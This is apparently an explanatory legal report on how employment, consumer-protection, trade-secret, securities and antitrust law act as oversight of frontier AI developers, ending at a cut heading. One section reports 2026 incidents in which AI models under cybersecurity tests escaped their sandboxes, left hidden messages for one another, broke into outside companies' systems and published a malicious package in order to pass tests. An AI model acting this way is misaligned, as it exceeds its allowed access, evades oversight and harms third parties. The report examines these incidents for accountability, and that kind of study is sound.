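# General-purpose law as de facto oversight of frontier AI developers

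## Which general laws reach AI companies, and what each can force them to do

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. For most purposes, American law treats them as ordinary businesses. Legislators wrote the rules on hiring and dismissing staff, selling subscriptions, guarding secrets, raising money and competing for companies of every kind, mostly long before large language models existed.

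General-purpose laws are laws that were not written specifically for AI. Laws written for AI, such as California's SB 53, are few and recent, and Congress has passed no comprehensive one. So regulators, state attorneys general, rivals, customers and former employees have used general-purpose laws instead, sometimes openly hoping to change a developer's safety conduct, meaning how it tests, secures, restrains, delays or describes its models. A law has leverage over safety conduct if it leads the company to do something it probably would not have done otherwise.

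### Information, cost and orders

A law can force a company to disclose information, make a course of action expensive, or order the company to do or stop something.

Who sees the information a company discloses depends on the channel through which it comes out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to hand over documents, give testimony or answer written questions before any lawsuit begins. These investigations are generally non-public, according to the FTC's overview of its powers (2025). In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents and question its people under oath, but judges often seal commercially sensitive material. A prospectus for investors, by contrast, is public. An official who learns of a weak safeguard through a confidential demand can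 act on it, but outside researchers and customers will not know about it.

Cost means damages, penalties, legal fees and senior staff time. It works by deterrence, so its effect depends on how large it is relative to the company. A fine of a few thousand dollars is trivial to a business that spends billions on computing.

Orders are the most direct instrument because they specify what a company must or must not do, but they are hard to get. A federal judge normally grants a temporary injunction, which applies while the case runs, only to a plaintiff who is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. Many orders come from settlements instead. A company that signs a consent order with the FTC admits no wrongdoing but agrees to specific terms, even if the underlying statute is vague, and each later breach can bring a civil penalty.

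### Five bodies of law

American employment is mostly "at will", so an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids, but several laws forbid retaliation for certain complaints. California's Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to an agency or a superior. The federal National Labor Relations Act protects workers (though not supervisors) who act together over pay and working conditions, and federal securities statutes protect people who report fraud on investors. Depending on the statute, the worker sues or complains to an agency, and can win reinstatement, back pay and sometimes further damages. A researcher who warns that a model is dangerous, but can't point to a law that the danger breaks, may fall outside all of these statutes, a gap that SB 53 partly fills.

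Consumer protection rests on deceptive-practices law, which forbids businesses to mislead consumers or treat them unfairly. The federal version, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, has separate tests for deception and unfairness. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The deception test applies to a developer that exaggerates its safeguards. To act against careless testing or a careless release, the Federal Trade Commission would have to show unfairness, but it could do so before any harm happened if substantial injury was likely.

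The FTC's powers to punish are weaker than its powers to investigate. According to the FTC, civil penalties are mostly for violations of something more specific than section 5: an existing order, a formal trade rule, or a standard from an earlier litigated case that the company actually knew about. For a new kind of misconduct, the agency usually has to win or negotiate an order first. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to. Private individuals cannot sue under the federal act, but the states have their own versions. State attorneys general can typically seek injunctions and penalties directly under these laws, many of which also let consumers sue.

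A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. For a frontier developer, that could be source code, a training method, or the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and its state counterparts forbid others to acquire, use or disclose such information by improper means. The owner can sue for an injunction, damages, and a further award of up to twice the damages if the theft was wilful and malicious. The Justice Department can prosecute serious cases as crimes. These laws usually keep information inside companies, and a company can also plead trade secrecy against a government that requires it to publish something. The federal act makes an exception for whistleblowers, giving immunity to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order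 to report a suspected violation of law.

Securities law protects people who buy investments. It forbids material misstatements, meaning false or misleading statements that a reasonable investor would consider important, and it requires companies that offer shares to the public to file a detailed description of the business, including risks that could harm the investment. The Securities and Exchange Commission can hold up an offering, sue for penalties and bar executives from running public companies. Investors can sue for their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate fraud. The law's value for safety is limited because companies owe these duties to investors, and so must disclose a danger to the public only to the extent that it could also hurt the investment, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. Accurate disclosure also satisfies the law, so a company may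 disclose an alarming risk and keep taking it.

Antitrust law forbids certain agreements among competitors, along with monopolization and harmful mergers. Its oldest statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, covers only unreasonable restraints of trade. According to the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws, however, courts condemn a few practices, such as price-fixing, without hearing any justification. Corporations face criminal fines of up to $100 million, or more if the gains or losses were larger, and individuals face up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors generally reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations. The Justice Department, the FTC and state attorneys general enforce these laws, but private parties bring most of the suits, according to the FTC's companion guide to the enforcers. A private plaintiff who wins recovers three times the loss and can obtain a court order against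 the practice. Antitrust law can conflict with AI safety, because a joint promise by rivals to slow down is also an agreement to compete less.

### A forecast from 2024

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), published by the Institute for Law & AI in July 2024, surveys what the US government could do about frontier models without new legislation. It sets a demanding standard, a regime that would track and license advanced AI hardware, the creation of frontier models and their release. Its short answer is that existing law could not deliver such a regime. It then lists existing authorities in descending order of relevance. The promising ones are the Defense Production Act, export controls, emergency economic powers, conditions on federal funding, and the FTC's consumer protection powers. Antitrust and copyright are among the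 less promising.

Bullock and colleagues thought the FTC was unlikely to license AI models, but that its powers might be useful for tracking them. The argument for a larger role came from data security, where the FTC had sued companies for handling customers' data carelessly, on the theory that this was an unfair practice under section 5 of the FTC Act. The vast majority of those cases ended in settlements that required particular security measures and outside audits. Several settlements over illegally collected data required companies to delete the models they had built with it. Bullock and colleagues suggested that the FTC could deal with AI developers in the same way, case by case, as a stopgap. They added that it might not, because the agency had shown little interest in AI safety in the broad sense and commentators considered section 5 an awkward tool for dangers such as weapons development.

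In the survey, antitrust law was mostly an obstacle to cooperation on safety. Rival developers might want to share safety test results, or to pause together once one of them built a dangerous model, but their lawyers would worry about the Sherman Act. The government could help by publishing guidance on which agreements it would tolerate, or the president could formally approve an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust suits.

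A general law such as copyright can have severe consequences for a developer whether or not its models are dangerous. In their survey, Bullock and colleagues concluded that statutory damages over one disputed set of training books could in theory exceed $15 billion, and that an injunction might briefly halt large training runs in the United States.

The ranking has limits as a prediction. It covers powers the government might use for tracking and licensing, but omits employment, trade-secret and securities law, which employees, rivals and investors do much to enforce. Strong legal powers can also go unused. The top-ranked authority, the Defense Production Act, was at the time the basis for a duty to report safety-test results to the Commerce Department. President Biden had imposed that duty through an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

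### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, while developers were testing their AI models for hacking ability, some of the models broke into outsiders' computers. Several of the later cases are based on these events, and the companies' own reports are the fullest accounts of them.

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It kept them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet connection, but the sandboxes could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. The models found previously unknown flaws in that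 service and used it to get onto the internet and to leave messages for one another. From July 10 they combined exposed login credentials with two more previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and they obtained a limited amount of private data. They did this to find a way to pass the test. Of the tasks they discussed in their messages, 93% were among the 198, out of 898, that OpenAI had never seen any of its models solve.

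According to OpenAI's account, one of its teams had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. When the package service failed in early July, the security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, because the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It called its findings preliminary and did not mention what its team had noticed in May.

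That announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it reported the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open. In four runs Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of software for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's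 application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed anything.

Six weeks later, on September 9, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also took back part of its July explanation, in which it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). After deeper analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuit of the task. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The revision still matters legally because a misconfigured test is a lapse in security, whereas a tendency in the model itself bears on what the company tells customers and investors about its product.

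The victims, though, were companies whose systems the models had entered, and none was harmed as a buyer of a chatbot. Anyone who brings a consumer protection case over the break-ins has to show that a statute about the treatment of consumers covers that kind of harm.

### What would count as leverage

Judging a law's leverage in a particular case requires four facts: what conduct the law applied to, what it revealed, what the company changed and when, and whether the change concerned the safety of frontier models. The last is easy to overlook. If a lawsuit made a chatbot subscription easier to cancel, consumer law would have worked as intended without making the models any safer.

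Timing is the harder problem, because the same bad event tends to lead to both a lawsuit and a repair. By late August 2026, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and begun to require monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning during tool-using training and tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, lists similar measures: a halt to cybersecurity tests, a pause of several weeks in riskier training, software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, and new rules for outside testers. Some of Anthropic's work came before the discovery of the break-ins. In April it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month, and around the same time it moved about 150 product engineers to security,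 reliability and privacy.

Two prominent court filings against OpenAI came after the summer's reforms. Walker (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against the company on Monday, September 28, and that a public-interest law group sued it over the Hugging Face breach the next day. If these filings had come in mid-July, the reforms would look like a response to them, even though the reforms, and quite possibly the reasons for them, would have been the same.

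On the same Monday, OpenAI announced that it was halting the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of poor results in safety tests. Those results are enough to explain the decision, and Florida's request for an injunction compels nothing until a judge grants it. Fear of liability may still have played some part, since releasing the model after those results would have given the state evidence to use in court. The timing does not fully rule out legal influence on the summer's changes either. According to Walker, the FTC's inquiry was under way before OpenAI's July disclosure, although the agency was still preparing its compulsory demands at the end of September.

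Better evidence of causation sometimes exists. A court order or settlement may spell out the change. Internal documents or testimony may tie a decision to legal advice, or a company may agree after a lawsuit to something it had previously refused. It also helps to compare the company with a rival that had the same problem but wasn't sued. Anthropic's review of its test runs, for example, can be traced to a blog post by a competitor, OpenAI. The review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure and looked for the same kind of event, and Anthropic named the disclosure as the reason.

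This standard will miss some real effects. When a company lawyer talks an executive out of a reckless release, there is no public record of it, so the provable changes are a minimum. Legal exposure can also be counterproductive, because companies that expect plaintiffs to cite their internal investigations have a reason to investigate less, or at least to write less down. Florida's request, for example, cited a news report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents.

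## Employment law: OpenAI and the staff who raised safety concerns

Safety researchers usually learn of a weak safeguard or an alarming test result before anyone outside the company, so what the public hears depends partly on what researchers can say without losing their jobs. OpenAI is based in California, where at-will employment lets a company dismiss someone even over a mistaken suspicion, so a dismissed researcher has to rely on laws against retaliation. Two public disputes at OpenAI bear on those laws, one over its exit agreements in 2024 and one over three dismissals in 2026.

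### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement after signing, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. A few days later Piper reported from the underlying documents that staff had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity, and that the company pressed some of them to decide within a week. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from its tender offers, the occasional organised sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares, so a person could keep their equity but never be able to sell it.

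Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so. Piper reported that Altman's signature was on incorporation papers that gave the company this power. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. In June it changed its rules on tender offers so that former staff could sell on the same terms as current staff. Former staff still had to keep OpenAI's information confidential.

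In early June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk, internally and in public, without fear of retaliation, according to The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, whereas many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

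In July, whistleblowers filed a formal complaint asking the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from contacting the commission about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Their letter alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clause made no exception for reports to the SEC, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that the agreements required staff to waive government whistleblower rewards. They also objected to the secrecy of the agreements. They wanted OpenAI to hand over every such contract, tell all past and present staff of their rights, and pay a fine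 for each improper agreement.

The rule was a sensible choice, because it applies to private companies as well as listed ones and the SEC does not have to show that a company ever used the offending clause. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering firm KBR paid $130,000 even though the commission knew of nobody the wording had silenced. Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity would therefore not have been a defence. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities violations. OpenAI could have complied by adding an exception for such reports and still forbidden former staff to tell anyone else that a model was dangerous.

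The penalties are also modest. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made staff waive whistleblower awards. That is about a ninth of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose. As of early 2024, the largest penalty for breaking the rule alone was the $18 million that J.P. Morgan's brokerage paid over agreements with its clients.

There is no public sign that the SEC or any other agency acted against OpenAI over the agreements. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so it may have asked questions in private. Members of Congress questioned the company openly. After news of the complaint, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to OpenAI about its safety commitments, according to Whistleblower Network News (*Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*). In August, Senator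 Chuck Grassley asked for records of changes to the agreements, of employees' requests to make disclosures, and of any SEC investigation, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of his letter.

OpenAI had made its main changes about seven weeks before the complaint became public. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the retreat to media coverage and write that the law offered little protection. The company's lawyers may well have seen legal risk too. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, had ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer breaks that law just by offering ordinary employees a severance agreement with broad bans on disparagement and disclosure. But OpenAI also used equity to compete with rivals for researchers, and it could hardly let them think it might take that equity back. This commercial pressure is enough to explain the quick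 retreat, even without legal risk.

### The dismissals of October 2026

The 2024 changes made it safer for former staff to criticise OpenAI, but did nothing to protect a current employee whom the company accuses of mishandling information.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

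OpenAI said publicly that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it could no longer trust them. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such sharing was part of it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with TechCrunch, a research leader praised the three for their contributions to AI safety and denied that the company had retaliated against them.

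According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. It also notes the recent arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. If these reports are right, OpenAI had reasons to worry about leaks that were unrelated to silencing critics. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, though, since many people use them routinely.

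The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and, in part, from one another. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that IT had not acted on her request to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Balesni had been working to keep models monitorable, so that people can still follow what they are doing and why. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

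On October 8 they published a four-page open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking a story to The Information, a technology news site, which had reported in September that the design of OpenAI's latest model, Astra, might make it harder to monitor. They wrote that Balesni had kept his superiors informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that the policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being developed while Korbak worked on it. Their main fear was that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing auditors' access.

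They asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to honour its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and to keep supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI agreed with those recommendations in the internal memo. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's public position that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

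Auditors' access was already in dispute. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research only six days of access. In a September letter to the company, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and given the auditors data on a single week of the models' activity. Auditors with such limited access depend heavily on what the company's staff feel able to explain.

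Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. As Constantin reports, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and requested answers by November 13. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. A letter from individual members of Congress has no legal force.

There is also no public sign that the three have sued or complained to an agency. They still have time to do either. A worker has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, so the three have until about the end of March 2027. Workers generally have three years to sue for retaliation under California's main whistleblower statute.

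OpenAI had faced similar accusations before. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that when the company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, its main official reason was a brainstorming memo he had shared with outside researchers months earlier. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that it would have given him just a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues use her case to show how hard it is to prove retaliation, since an employer can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal, and that reason is sometimes true.

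### Which disclosures the law protects

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the state's main whistleblower provision, covers reports to an agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct a violation. It also covers reports made as part of an employee's normal duties, which matters for people whose job is to find problems. If the employer had mixed motives for a dismissal, the worker has to show only that the report contributed to it. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway for legitimate reasons.

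A reasonable belief is enough, but it must concern a statute or regulation that the company may have broken. The section also exempts employers that act against staff for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, so an employee who sends a regulator a model's design as evidence takes more risk than one who describes the problem in general terms.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection for staff at frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or people with the relevant authority inside the company. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the high threshold for catastrophic risk,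 which is more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The right to report violations of SB 53 may be more useful, because the statute requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company promises in its framework to monitor certain tests but doesn't, an employee can report a breach of law. Section 1102.5 lets staff with no responsibility for safety report it too.

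SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to prevent these reports. The 2024 exit agreement would therefore be unlawful today to the extent that it stopped such an employee from going to the attorney general. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. California's older whistleblower rules do not require regular reports to directors about staff concerns.

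The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose secrets in confidential reports to officials or lawyers, or in court documents filed under seal. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who never received the notice. The immunity lets a worried researcher show a lawyer the evidence without fear of a trade-secret suit, but it does not stop the employer from dismissing the researcher.

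The National Labor Relations Act is the only one of these laws that can protect a statement to the press, but its purpose is to protect employees who act together over their pay or conditions, including when they appeal to outsiders for support. The act does not cover supervisors or managers, so it may not protect many senior researchers. It is also poorly suited to protecting warnings about danger to the public. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. In 2004 the labour board decided that the act did not protect two nursing-home workers who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were concerned about the residents and not their own conditions. An AI researcher who warns that a model could harm the public is in much the same position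 as those workers.

| Law | What the disclosure must concern | To a regulator | To an outside evaluator | To the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | A suspected violation of law | Yes | No | No |
| SB 53 (staff responsible for safety risks only) | A catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 | Yes, to the state attorney general or a federal authority | No | No |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (immunity from liability only) | A suspected violation of law | Yes, in confidence | No | No |
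| National Labor Relations Act | Pay or working conditions, as part of joint action | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | A possible securities violation | Yes, to the SEC | No | No |

### How the three researchers would fare

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, lead author of the 2024 survey of existing authorities, commented in early October, when little was known about the facts. Nolan quotes him as saying that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that covers disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thought there probably should not be one. He added that this did not settle whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three.

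His reading fits the statutes, and Korbak's case shows how harsh the result can be. Suppose, as Korbak says, that OpenAI gave him the job of talking to METR, that he did it in good faith, and that the company then dismissed him for how he did it. He would still have no whistleblower claim based on those conversations, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. An at-will employer can decide afterwards that an employee should have said something different, and dismiss the employee for it.

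Balesni has a more promising argument. According to the open letter, he coordinated with executives and board members and checked his actions with his superiors. If he told any of them that the company was about to break a law or its own published safety framework, that conversation could count as a protected report, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. The public accounts do not show that he framed his concerns this way, and researchers discussing whether a new design will be harder to monitor do not usually cite a statute.

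Wang's claim would depend on OpenAI's motive. She does not describe the email as a whistleblower's disclosure, so she would need to show that she had made some other protected report, and then argue that the company used the email as a pretext. California also forbids employers from controlling their workers' political activities, which all three could possibly use as another argument. Each had posted on X in September about safety concerns or in favour of slower development, and a court might regard a public call to slow down AI as political. They would still need evidence that OpenAI dismissed them at least partly because of the posts.

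The legal position would have been different if the staff had taken their concerns to the state. That same week California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, so he had an obvious interest in a protected report as well as the power to receive one. A safety researcher might reasonably prefer METR, whose staff can judge a technical claim about a model, and which was already examining the incident at OpenAI's invitation. But the law gives the researcher a strong incentive to go to the attorney general instead.

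Bullock's view that the law should not protect disclosures to private recipients is defensible. If any employee could send whatever seemed important to an outside group of their choice, a company could not protect its designs, and the group would have no duty to the public. A legislature could address both problems by approving particular evaluators and requiring them to keep the information confidential. Neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 does this.

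The colleagues who stayed may have the clearest legal protection. Forlini reports that Wang urged OpenAI's employees to take a stand against dismissals of this kind. If several non-supervisory employees did so together, for instance by signing a petition, they would be protesting about their own job security, which the National Labor Relations Act covers. Their protection would be less certain if they protested about the dangers that staff had warned of.

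A lawsuit by the three could be worthwhile even with a modest chance of success. If it survived OpenAI's first motion to dismiss, they could demand the investigation file and question executives under oath about the reasons for the decision. OpenAI has so far avoided giving those reasons in detail, and no law has required it to disclose them.

### Dangers that break no law

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who saw the risk of the Hugging Face break-in beforehand, believed it was a substantial and specific danger to the public, and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether current whistleblower law would protect that person. Federal law protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud on investors, but generally not those who warn about AI. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though New York's also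 covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin reports that Casar and his colleagues described this exchange in their October letter, citing The New York Times, and complained that OpenAI had left it out of its August reply to an earlier inquiry. There is no report that OpenAI punished the two employees.

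To be protected by whistleblower law, staff who warned about poor monitoring would have needed to connect it to a broken law, perhaps through a promise in OpenAI's safety framework, or to a fear of catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 requires. The actual breach exposed a limited amount of private data, which was far below that scale. An employee can have a stronger claim after such a breach than before it, because breaking into another company's computers may be a crime, whereas inadequate monitoring often is not. Even a protected warning might have made no difference here, since whistleblower law prohibits an employer from punishing an employee for giving a warning but doesn't require the employer to act on it.

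An employee with a good lawyer can sometimes find a violation. If the company has told investors that it monitors its models closely, and it does not, it may have violated securities law, and reporting this to the SEC brings federal protection against retaliation. If the company has told customers the same thing, it may have broken deceptive-practices law, and section 1102.5 applies. This approach depends on a false claim about safety, so it fails when the company describes a dangerous practice honestly or says nothing about it.

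Otherwise the employee can resign and speak in general terms. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic did this that month, and that the warning about existential risk went viral. At OpenAI, because of the changes made in 2024, this route costs an employee less than it cost Kokotajlo. But the duty of confidentiality continues after the job ends, so a former employee who wants to avoid a lawsuit has to leave out the test results and internal messages that would make the warning convincing.

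The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. It would protect staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has not broken a law. Federal employees have had protection under that standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before anyone may speak. The bill would also bar companies from using agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into private arbitration.

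In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower provisions. As of late August none of the three had become law. Lau and colleagues report that binding safeguards stalled in Congress in September, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety measures.

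Grassley's bill covers reports to superiors, federal officials and Congress, so it would have helped the two employees who warned about monitoring if OpenAI had retaliated against them. It would not have helped Korbak, because it does not cover reports to outside evaluators.

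## State consumer protection: the attempt to halt OpenAI's model development

State attorneys general can sue a company without waiting for a whistleblower or an injured customer. Since June 2026, nine of them have sued OpenAI under state deceptive-practices laws. Most of their allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially teenagers. But Florida and several of the other states have also asked judges to restrict how OpenAI builds and tests unreleased models. If a judge agreed, consumer protection law would regulate part of frontier AI development.

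### Florida's complaint

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued first, on June 1, in Highlands County. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit has ten counts against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and disgorgement of any profits OpenAI made unlawfully. Florida relies on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on older judge-made doctrines, including negligence, liability for defective products, and public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably endangers or disturbs a community.

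In its deception claim, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) compares OpenAI's marketing with its product. It cites OpenAI's assurances to parents, advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a pocket team of PhD-level experts. It then describes cases in which ChatGPT allegedly helped people plan shootings or encouraged them to kill themselves, and cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is core to its mission. Because that statement is about the company's conduct, careless testing could make it false even if the chatbot worked well.

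Uthmeier named Altman in the lawsuit, alleging that Altman personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and decided which features went into production. A penalty too small to matter much to a company valued at more than $850 billion could still be serious for one person, although companies often cover such costs for their executives. Florida prosecutors were separately conducting a criminal investigation. They had read ChatGPT's conversations with a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

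In June, Florida was not trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a summary of the suit by the privacy group EPIC, does not list a halt to development among the state's requests.

OpenAI first moved the case to federal court, as a defendant can when a suit depends on federal law. According to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026), OpenAI pointed to the complaint's references to the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law on data from children under 13. Florida had anticipated this argument and disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint, explaining that it cited federal statutes only as evidence of public policy. On July 10 the state asked the federal court to send the case back. In mid-September, Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to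 state court* (2026) that a federal judge had done so.

That is the only known ruling in the nine state cases. It gave Florida the court it wanted, and federal law generally bars appeals from this kind of order. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI had misled anyone.

### The motion to stop new models

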